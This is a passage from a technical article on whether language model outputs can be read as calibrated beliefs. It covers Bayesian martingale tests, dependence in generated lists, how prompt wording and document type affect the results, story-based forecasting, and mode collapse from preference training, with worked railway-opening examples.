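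Suppose a model also starts at 2/3 but overreacts, going to 0.80 after generating a head and 0.55 after generating a tail. Its average forecast for heads rises to about 0.72, even though it hasn't seen another flip. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

The researchers tested for this in models that are now several generations old: Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model received a list of real observations and continued it many times. One test statistic measured how much the average drifted between early and late items in the continuation, and the other measured how much the association between items changed with the distance between them. The researchers then checked whether both statistics fell within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced from the same data.

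The first of three experiments used coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. After 50 real flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. The second experiment used numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. The third used short texts about patients in which a disease was more common among those with a symptom, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

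Violations may increase with length simply because errors accumulate. If a model has a small chance of going wrong at each step, a long chain will probably contain an error. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues raise this explanation themselves and mostly used short chains because of it. The failures on bell-curve numbers and patients also occurred in continuations only half as long as the real data, so accumulated errors can't easily explain everything, though they may explain much of the difference between 25 and 100 flips.

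Madden applies the result to simulated surveys. If a model generates respondents one at a time and keeps them all in its context, its prediction for the 100th may depend on whether it generated the 51st or the 99th first. Madden advises drawing each respondent independently, without feeding earlier outputs back into the prompt. This removes the order problem, but only samples that are generated with earlier outputs in context could reveal the model's uncertainty about θ.

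Newer work suggests that the drift can be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text, and read its exact probabilities at every step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt largely removed the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that earlier answers give the model a summary of how uncertain it is.

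They also caution that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Failing the martingale tests can show that a model's chains don't express a coherent belief about θ, but a model that passed every test might still know very little. The formula in the coin example, which adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of flips, satisfies the property exactly but contains no knowledge of coins beyond the observed flips. A language model that had learned to copy the proportions in its context would pass for the same reason. When the probabilities drift, the researcher must also decide whether to treat the model's starting probability or the one it settles on as its opinion.

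### Close to Bayesian without being exchangeable

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that language models are not exactly exchangeable, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions, but they dispute how much this matters. They propose measuring the effect by code length, the number of bits needed to record what happened using the model's predictions. Recording an outcome to which the model gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so an outcome the model confidently predicted takes few. If the ideal forecast for heads is 0.70 and the model gives 0.65, recording each flip takes about 0.008 extra bits on average.

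After 256 binary observations, like coin flips, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 used 0.020 and 0.011 more bits than necessary to encode the next one. The Bayesian forecast and the plain frequency of past outcomes differ most when there are only a few observations, and in those cases the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian forecast. Chlon and colleagues traced the sensitivity to order to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is in the text. When they restarted the position count within each example, the variation due to order fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers they trained without positional encoding showed almost no such variation.

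This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failed tests make language models useless as predictors, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to read a credence off a model. For a balanced coin, an excess of 0.020 bits corresponds to an error of about eight percentage points, though the 7-billion-parameter model was about four points from the Bayesian forecast on average. The excess also adds up over a sequence. If it stayed at 0.020 bits per flip for 100 flips, it would total 2 bits, and the Bayesian forecaster would typically have given the whole sequence four times the probability that the model did.

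The two groups also tested different things. Chlon and colleagues measured predictions after real observations, and 256 real flips leave little doubt about a coin's bias. Falck and colleagues measured what happens when a model continues from its own output. A model can do well at the first task and still drift at the second, which is the one that matters for inferring the model's uncertainty from chains.

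### Many items in one list

Researchers often ask for a hundred examples in a single response because it is cheaper than running the model a hundred times. Each example then depends on the ones before it. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave six models a table showing how often each combination of values of three or four variables had occurred, and asked for a numbered list of random samples with the same probabilities. For a table of twelve combinations, the list had 84 items.

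Pournemat and colleagues checked the lists in two ways. The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each item with the one before it. It is near 2 for independent items and near 0 when neighbours closely resemble each other. The six models scored between 0.002 and 0.636, and even the highest score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between neighbours. The second check measured how unpredictable the next item is given the current one, with a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.195 and 0.608, and the researchers classified all six as producing dependent samples. The second check is weaker evidence because a list of 84 items has only about seven successors for each of the twelve outcomes, so even truly random items would score low. The Durbin–Watson result doesn't have this problem, since independent items should score near 2 however one numbers the outcomes.

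One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, generated a description of this process. The description included a plan to write each combination as many times as its count required, and a statement that the list should then be shuffled but that the model couldn't shuffle it. A list like this isn't exchangeable, because the items come in blocks, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Yet in some lists, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini matched the target frequencies more closely than samples of the same size from an ordinary random number generator. A model that works from a quota avoids the chance deviations found in random samples. The usual formula for the standard error can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty. If a model writes exactly 70 late openings in every list of 100, the share doesn't vary between lists, but the formula gives a margin of error of nine percentage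 points. If it settles on one storyline and makes all 100 lines late or all 100 punctual, the whole list carries no more information than its first item.

Separate runs make the samples independent, but the outcomes may still not occur in the proportions given in the prompt. When Pournemat and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely produced the rare ones. The same model could therefore reproduce a distribution in a list and fail to reproduce it across independent runs. A researcher who counted outcomes across the runs would have a valid confidence interval for the model's output probabilities, but those probabilities would differ from the ones in the prompt.

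## How much do the results depend on the prompt's wording and the kind of document requested?

Researchers who count late openings are rarely interested in one particular prompt. They could have asked for "a news report about the opening of the new line", "a newspaper article on the line's first day" or "press coverage of the railway's launch", and would have interpreted the results the same way. If the three requests produce different shares of late openings, the result depends partly on which one the researchers happened to use.

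### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) recounts a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. One experimenter wants to show that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another wants to show the opposite, though there is no difference. Each picks a list of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. Both can get a statistically significant result, because one list happens to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Testing more people makes each result look more reliable, even though the difference comes from the words on the list.

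The effect of the words varies from one choice of words to the next, which makes it a random effect, but both experimenters have treated it as a fixed effect, one that would be the same whichever words they chose. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In research on language models, the prompt takes the place of the word list, and the fallacy is to assume that results from one wording hold for every wording that asks the same thing.

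Ball and colleagues measured how much wording can matter. They gave GPT-4 random lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. GPT-4 was right in 48.2% of 500 runs when the question came before the list, and in 76.2% when the list came first. The usual margin of error for either figure is about four percentage points. With the question first, replacing the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Ball and colleagues note that the usual margin is only a lower bound if anything besides the sampled lists affects the result. This point still holds even though GPT-4 is an old model and the percentages are out of date.

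### What 1,000 reports from one prompt are worth

For a single model, the variance of the answers has two components. One lies between prompts, because some wordings produce more late openings than others. The other lies between runs, because reports from the same prompt differ by chance. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. The average of m reports from one randomly chosen prompt then has the variance

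(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of a single report. For m independent reports it would be σ²/m, so the bracket shows how much the shared prompt inflates the variance. Statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing the number of reports by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information.

Suppose that across all reasonable wordings of the railway prompt, the share of late openings has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance between wordings is then 0.15² = 0.0225. The total variance of a report coded as late or on time is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so ρ, the fraction of the variance due to wording, is 0.0225/0.21, or 0.107. With 1,000 reports from one prompt, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.107, or about 108, so the reports provide as much information as about 9 independent observations. With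 50 reports from each of 20 wordings, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.107 = 6.25, and the 1,000 reports provide as much information as 160 independent observations.

| Wordings × reports from each | Effective sample size | 95% margin for the average across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 9 | ±30 points |
| 5 × 200 | 45 | ±13 points |
| 20 × 50 | 160 | ±7 points |
| 100 × 10 | 509 | ±4 points |
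| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

The usual formula ignores the prompt and gives about three points in every row. A researcher can't compensate by sampling more reports from a single prompt, because even a million would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or 9.3, independent observations.

Collecting more data from one prompt can make a confidence interval more likely to miss the average across wordings, because the interval narrows around the share for that one wording. If the shares for different wordings follow a bell curve, the usual 95% interval contains the average across wordings about 43% of the time with 100 reports and only 15% of the time with 1,000. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data. Three language models judged which of two chatbot answers was better in 4,676 comparisons,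 using five wordings of the instructions. Intervals based on one model and one wording were about right with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all fifteen combinations only 78% of the time.

These calculations need the spread between wordings, which can't be estimated from one prompt. With 20 wordings, the researcher can calculate a share for each and treat the 20 shares as observations. In the railway example, their standard deviation would be about 0.16, slightly more than 0.15 because each share comes from only 50 reports. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.036, and doubling that gives the seven-point margin. It is harder to say which population the wordings represent. Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases, and 20 paraphrases by one model may be more alike than 20 requests by different people. The margin would then be too small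 to cover the variation in people's requests.

### How large is the prompt's share?

The most direct measurement comes from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each, or 12,000 responses in all. A response gets two scores, one for the average originality of its ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and one for the number of ideas. The statistical model for a score Y, with model m, prompt p and run r, is

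Y = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ.

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the prompt, αβ is how particular models react to particular prompts, and ε is the remaining variation between runs. The variances of α, β, αβ and ε add up to the total variance.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
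| Model and prompt together | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Run | 10.56% | 33.70% |

A researcher who samples from only one model should leave out the first row, which makes prompts matter more for the number of ideas than the 4.22% suggests. About 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in the number of ideas lies between prompts, counting each model's particular reactions to them. A thousand responses to one prompt would then be equivalent to about 1.2 independent observations for originality and 3.2 for the number of ideas. The railway example has a lower ρ, at 0.107.

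However, some of the ten prompts changed the request itself. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, which raised average originality from the baseline of 3.49 to 3.89. Another told it to avoid generic ideas, which raised the average to 3.81. Four minor variations changed the phrasing, the format or the order of the information, or added spelling mistakes. They averaged between 3.48 and 3.63, which Haase and colleagues judged on a par with the baseline. The variance between the averages of the baseline and these four is about a seventh of the variance between the averages of all ten.

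A small effect can account for most of the variance if runs of the same prompt barely differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 3.48 and 3.71 on the baseline and its minor variations, while runs of one prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.08. Wording therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the variance, even though a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale matters little. For the railway, a researcher should look at the spread in percentage points before considering ρ.

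Two other measurements suggest that wording can matter more than chance in different kinds of tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that use images to score a robot's progress on an instruction. Repeating the same call ten times gave an average standard deviation of 0.09, while paraphrasing the instruction gave 0.52, so paraphrasing accounted for roughly 97% of the variance. In *AlienBench* (2026), models wrote ten responses to each of five rewordings of one open-ended prompt, and the responses were scored for novelty. One model averaged 5.16 under the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under the others. Correlations between the model rankings under any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. With only ten responses per wording, some of these differences come from random variation between runs.

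Wording mattered less in Messing's other two applications. In one, three judge models decided whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final average, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. In the other, three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, under four wordings. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

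These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Haase and colleagues, because Messing divides up the variance of a final average over many questions, not of single responses. In the safety data, a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others. These effects partly cancel out when a researcher averages over judges, but not when a researcher uses only one model. Even so, the MMLU result is good evidence that wording matters little when a question has one correct answer, the model usually gets it right and every version specifies the same answer format. A request for a news report about a future opening meets none of these conditions.

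### Differences produced by the scoring

Some apparent effects of wording come from how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. These scores were based on the probabilities of the answer options, not on what the model wrote. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, because Gemma-2 had been giving much the same answers under every template.

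Similarly, in Messing's MMLU experiment, a fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded this wording, but counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

The same could happen with the railway reports. If a program identifies late openings by searching for the word "delayed", a prompt that leads the model to write "pushed back to the spring" instead would seem to produce more punctual openings. A researcher who finds a large difference between two prompt wordings should therefore read some of the reports before concluding that the model changed its claims.

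Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for questions with known answers, but less completely than the figures for Gemma-2 suggest, because an average can hold steady while many individual answers change. They also had people check the answers to 50 questions per set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome, even though there was almost no randomness between runs because the models always chose the most probable token. On a set of very hard science questions, only 52% were stable.

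Using a language model as the scorer also introduces a second prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models on five wordings of the same scoring instructions. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same wording gave a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, average agreement was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for judging correctness and 0.28 for rating open-ended responses. People who scored answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80.

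This doesn't overturn the result for Gemma-2, because Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed, got nearly identical scores from a second judge and found that the scores closely matched human ratings. It does matter for coding synthetic documents. "Did the line open after the announced date?" is close to a factual question, and several wordings of the coding instructions will probably produce the same answer. "Does the report portray the project as a failure?" is much closer to the open-ended ratings. A researcher who varied the prompt for the reports but used a single wording for the coder would still commit the fixed-effect fallacy when coding.

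### A different document is a larger change

Asking for a planning memo instead of a news report changes the purpose of the text as well as the wording of the prompt. Each kind of document has its own version of the ratio that led a model with a credence of 0.4 to write "late" in 70% of news reports. If the ratio is still 3.5 for news reports, but 1 for planning memos and 0.5 for the operator's brochures, a model with the same credence writes "late" in 70% of the news reports, 40% of the memos and 25% of the brochures.

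Averaging over twenty wordings of the news prompt would give a precise estimate of the 70% but wouldn't help the researcher estimate the 40%. Averaging over document types doesn't help either, because the researcher has no basis for choosing which types to include. The mean of the three shares is 45%, but it would be 55% without the brochures. Messing's method treats prompts as random draws only if they all measure the same thing, which requires the same task and the same answer format. Under that rule, the researcher can average over wordings within a document type but must report a separate result for each type.

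The boundary between the two is not always clear. In the bottle experiment, one minor variation added only that each idea should be a single sentence with "no titles or colons". The models followed this formatting rule almost perfectly, but it also changed the content of their ideas, which became more alike, and the share of unique ones fell by 5.9 percentage points.

### Do stories forecast better than direct questions?

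Some kinds of document might bring out a model's knowledge better than others. Pham and Cunningham (2024) thought fiction did this better than direct questions, in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. In 2023 they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on events of 2022. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants ran each prompt 50 times, for 100 runs in all.

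GPT-4 named the actual winner far more often in stories:

| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 often didn't name just one person, which explains much of the gap between the low direct percentages and those from the stories, but not all of it. For Best Actor, it gave several names in 26% of runs and made no prediction in almost half. Of the 26 runs that named one person, 19 (73%) named the winner, Will Smith. For Best Actress, 13 of the 59 runs that named one person (22%) named the winner, compared with 42% in the stories.

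The stories also made GPT-3.5 more consistent when it was wrong. It named J. K. Simmons as Best Supporting Actor in 83% of stories and Olivia Colman as Best Actress in 69%, but neither won. Five awards are also far too few to test calibration, however many times the assistants ran the prompts.

Even within fiction, the results depended on the character. GPT-4 refused to predict monthly inflation directly, and its figures were mostly wrong when it wrote a lecture by an unnamed economics professor. When it wrote a speech by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, the range of its answers included consumers' average expectation in every month. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt made the figures in Powell's speech lower and less accurate. If the figures had only reflected the model's credence about inflation, the speaker's job should have made no difference.

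Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared the two formats on a much larger scale and found the reverse. Lu gave 12 models 334 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, about events after the models' training data ended. Both prompts included the same news summaries. The direct prompt told the model to forecast as an expert would, giving a range and then a probability. The story prompt asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event on the day the answer became known. Lu ran each prompt five times per question and calculated the Brier score of the median probability. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

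| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1810 | 0.2345 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 |

Of the 12 models, all but Qwen3-235B did worse in stories. The difference for some models, such as GPT-4o, is too small to mean much, but for o3 it is nearly three standard errors. On another 130 questions, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, ten models did worse in stories and two Qwen models did better.

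Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The simplest is that direct questions in 2023 often got no forecast, so almost any prompt that produced one would have scored higher. In Lu's experiment, direct questions nearly always produced a probability, so stories no longer had that advantage.

The two experiments also measured success differently. A presenter opening an envelope has to announce one name. Suppose a model gives a nominee a 60% chance and names that nominee in every story. If the nominee wins, the stories are right 100% of the time, whereas a direct forecast of 60% would look less certain. But treating the stories as a forecast of 100% gives an expected Brier score of 0.40, while a forecast of 60% gives 0.24, which is better. A format that turns a modest preference into a unanimous answer therefore looks excellent on a few awards that the favourite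 wins and poor across hundreds of questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Lu's stories the two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

A third possibility is that fiction helps a model use what it learned in training, which matters less when the prompt supplies the relevant news. Lu also had to specify in the fiction prompt that the two experts are never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they lament a failed prediction. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same models the same questions with and without news, and require a probability in both formats. For now, Lu's result is the stronger evidence about forecasting, since it rests on hundreds of outcomes and a score that rewards honest probabilities. Pham and Cunningham provide better evidence that the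 type of document can change how often a model makes a claim.

### Evidence and its framing

A prompt may also contain information about the event, so a different answer can be reasonable. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 forecasting questions with and without ten news snippets. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% and lowered it on entertainment from 64% to 44%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so these are changes of seven and five questions, but the models' explanations show how news can mislead. Without news, a model correctly answered no when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered yes. A few worried headlines in a railway prompt could raise the share of late openings in the same way.

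In October 2026, Jhang (2026, *Hearsay or Fact?*) tested the effect of framing alone on 15 model configurations by keeping the information the same. Each item describes a situation and a hypothesis, followed by a sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then asked for the probability of the hypothesis.

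With the first introduction, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. The second introduction reduced the movement in 14 of the 15 configurations, by up to 8.9 points, and the reduction was statistically significant in 13. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the movement fell from 25.3 points to about 19.9.

A sensible reader also gives less weight to hearsay, so a smaller movement is no sign of incoherence, and the items don't specify how large it should be. Two other results are harder to explain as caution. Adding "Someone said that" made the probability move in the wrong direction more often in the three main configurations. In OLMo-2, a small open model, this rose from 16.3% to 22.1% of cases. General distrust of anonymous sources should also have reduced the movement whether the evidence was for or against the hypothesis. In OLMo-2,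 the phrase cut the average movement from 14.4 points to 4.7 for supporting evidence but left it almost unchanged for opposing evidence.

Jhang also varied the form of the answer, asking for either one probability or five weighted estimates, which Jhang then averaged. With a single probability, 42% of OLMo-2's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. With five estimates, only 4.9% were, but the average movement also fell from 20.0 points to 6.3. For gpt-6.1-sol, such extreme answers fell from 25.2% to 14.4%, and the average movement fell only from 25.3 points to 22.8. Asking a model for a number avoids the conventions of news writing, but the number still depends on the form of answer requested. This dependence was much greater for OLMo-2, the weaker of the two models.

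## What does mode collapse do to the sample?

So far, the share of late openings has changed because the prompt changed, but training can change it too. Post-training often causes mode collapse, in which the model's generations concentrate on a few typical outputs. A researcher who samples 1,000 reports from such a model may get 1,000 versions of almost the same story. The repetition could come from what the model has learned about railways or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

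### How a reward changes the share

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its prediction serves as a reward. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the aim as maximizing

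average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the original output distribution and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible π follows the standard formula given earlier, in which each text y has a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

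where r(y) is the text's reward.

Suppose the base model writes "late" in 70% of its train reports. Raters like upbeat news, so each on-time report earns one more unit of reward than a late one. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the on-time reports by exp(2), or 7.39, which raises it from 0.30 to 2.22. The late reports keep their weight of 0.70, so their share falls to 0.70/2.92, or 24%, even though training added no information about how often trains are late.

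The penalty explains why the late reports don't disappear. Leaving the share at 70% would score 0.30, the average reward with no penalty. Never writing "late" would raise the average reward to 1 but incur a penalty of 0.60, for a score of 0.40. A share of 24% scores 0.54, the highest possible. With a smaller β, the best share is lower:

| β | Share of reports saying "late" |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 70% |
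| 2 | 59% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 4% |

The equation for the perfect predictor of newspapers turned a credence of 40% into odds of 7 to 3 for "late". The reward adds a factor that divides those odds by 7.39, which gives the 24%. The first distortion raises the share of "late" and the second lowers it. If the reward gap had been 0.63 instead of 1, they would have cancelled out and left the share at 40%. A researcher who read that share as the model's credence would have been correct only by coincidence.

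Real training only approximates this optimum. The penalty also preserves variety less than one might expect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work showing that under common choices of reward and penalty, the optimal distribution is itself concentrated.

### Why familiar text wins

In the railway example, raters rewarded a cheerful tone. Zhang and colleagues argue that they also reward familiarity itself, because people tend to like text that is easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

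r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

The first part is the text's real quality. The second is larger for texts that the base model considers probable, and α sets its strength. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several texts are equally good, the exponential is the same for all of them, so training only raises their old probabilities to the power γ. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on single tokens, but training applies the power to whole texts.

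To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters found the more typical answer more helpful on average. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. This is good evidence that α is positive. These estimates can't be used to predict the size of γ, because the researchers measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text.

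Suppose that α equals β, so that γ is 2, and treat each storyline about the railway as a single text:

| Storyline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling faults delay the opening | 40% | 56% |
| The line opens on time | 30% | 32% |
| A contractor's bankruptcy delays it | 15% | 8% |
| A court case delays it | 10% | 4% |
| A flooded tunnel delays it | 5% | 1% |

The share of late openings falls only from 70% to 68%, but signalling faults now cause most of the delays and the flooded tunnel almost never appears. If the four causes of delay had been equally common at first, the late share would have fallen to 58%. The same sharpening can therefore distort the overall percentage or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how many different stories support each answer.

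Studies agree less about which stage of post-training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. But Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which some model families lost the most variety during training on examples and others during DPO. They also cite a study of reinforcement learning that found less diversity in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

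### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting remedy called Verbalized Sampling. A user who wants a joke about coffee, for example, asks for five jokes and a probability for each. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution, it should give something close to the one it learned in pretraining.

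In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit over a simpler prompt that asks for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8% with the simpler prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%.

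Zhang and colleagues also asked models to name a US state. Direct requests kept producing California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities instead, their average over ten trials was close to the frequency of each state's name in a public pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The method thus recovered how often people write about each state. In the railway example, a method that worked equally well would bring the share of late openings from 24% back to the newspapers' 70%, even though the model's credence was 40% throughout.

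### Two clusters or one river?

The best-known claim about collapse comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They chose 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had asked, and sampled 50 responses to each from every model. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote word for word the same motto for a social media page.

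In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 responses seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 mostly newer models and 50 responses from each. They had a language model record what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses contained several metaphors. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also reanalyzed 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and found the river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

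| | Jiang and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses about time | 25 models, 50 each | 15 models, 50 each |
| Pattern | Two clusters, river and weaver | One dominant image, the river, and a long tail |
| Pairs used for comparison | Responses to different requests | Responses to the same request with different ideas |
| Typical similarity of those pairs | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
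| Average similarity within one model | Above 0.8 in 79% of cases | 0.805 |

The choice of comparison makes a large difference. A metaphor about time and a blurb for an invented religion have almost nothing in common, so comparing them reveals little about how similar two metaphors about time would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues describe such pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase variety.

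The claim of two clusters fails under this re-analysis. The choice of topic also favoured the original claim, since time was the least diverse of twelve topics when the researchers compared responses from the same model. But the river still dominates, and responses from the same model still have an average similarity of about 0.8. Pairs from the original study also pass the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

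Neither group has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a thousand human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them as a baseline.

They did find that rewording the request helps. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses they could classify to about 35%. But they could classify fewer of the responses, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

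The dispute is a reason not to use similarity scores to measure agreement between the railway reports. Two reports on the same opening share a subject, place names and a format, so they could easily score above 0.8 even if the line opens late in one and on time in the other. A researcher has to code the claim in each report, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with the metaphors.

### A lighthouse in half of the stories

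If a model's output frequencies reflected its training data, elements common in its stories would also be common in that data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* with 20,000 stories from four models, using five simple prompts such as "Write a story." Eleven words accounted for much of the repetition, and at least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

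The researchers then looked for the source. The name Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data. In the 78,958 stories used for its post-training, the name occurred 52.7 times per million words, more often than in any other part of the data but far less often than in the output. Only 3,053 of these stories, or 3.8%, contained any of the eleven words.

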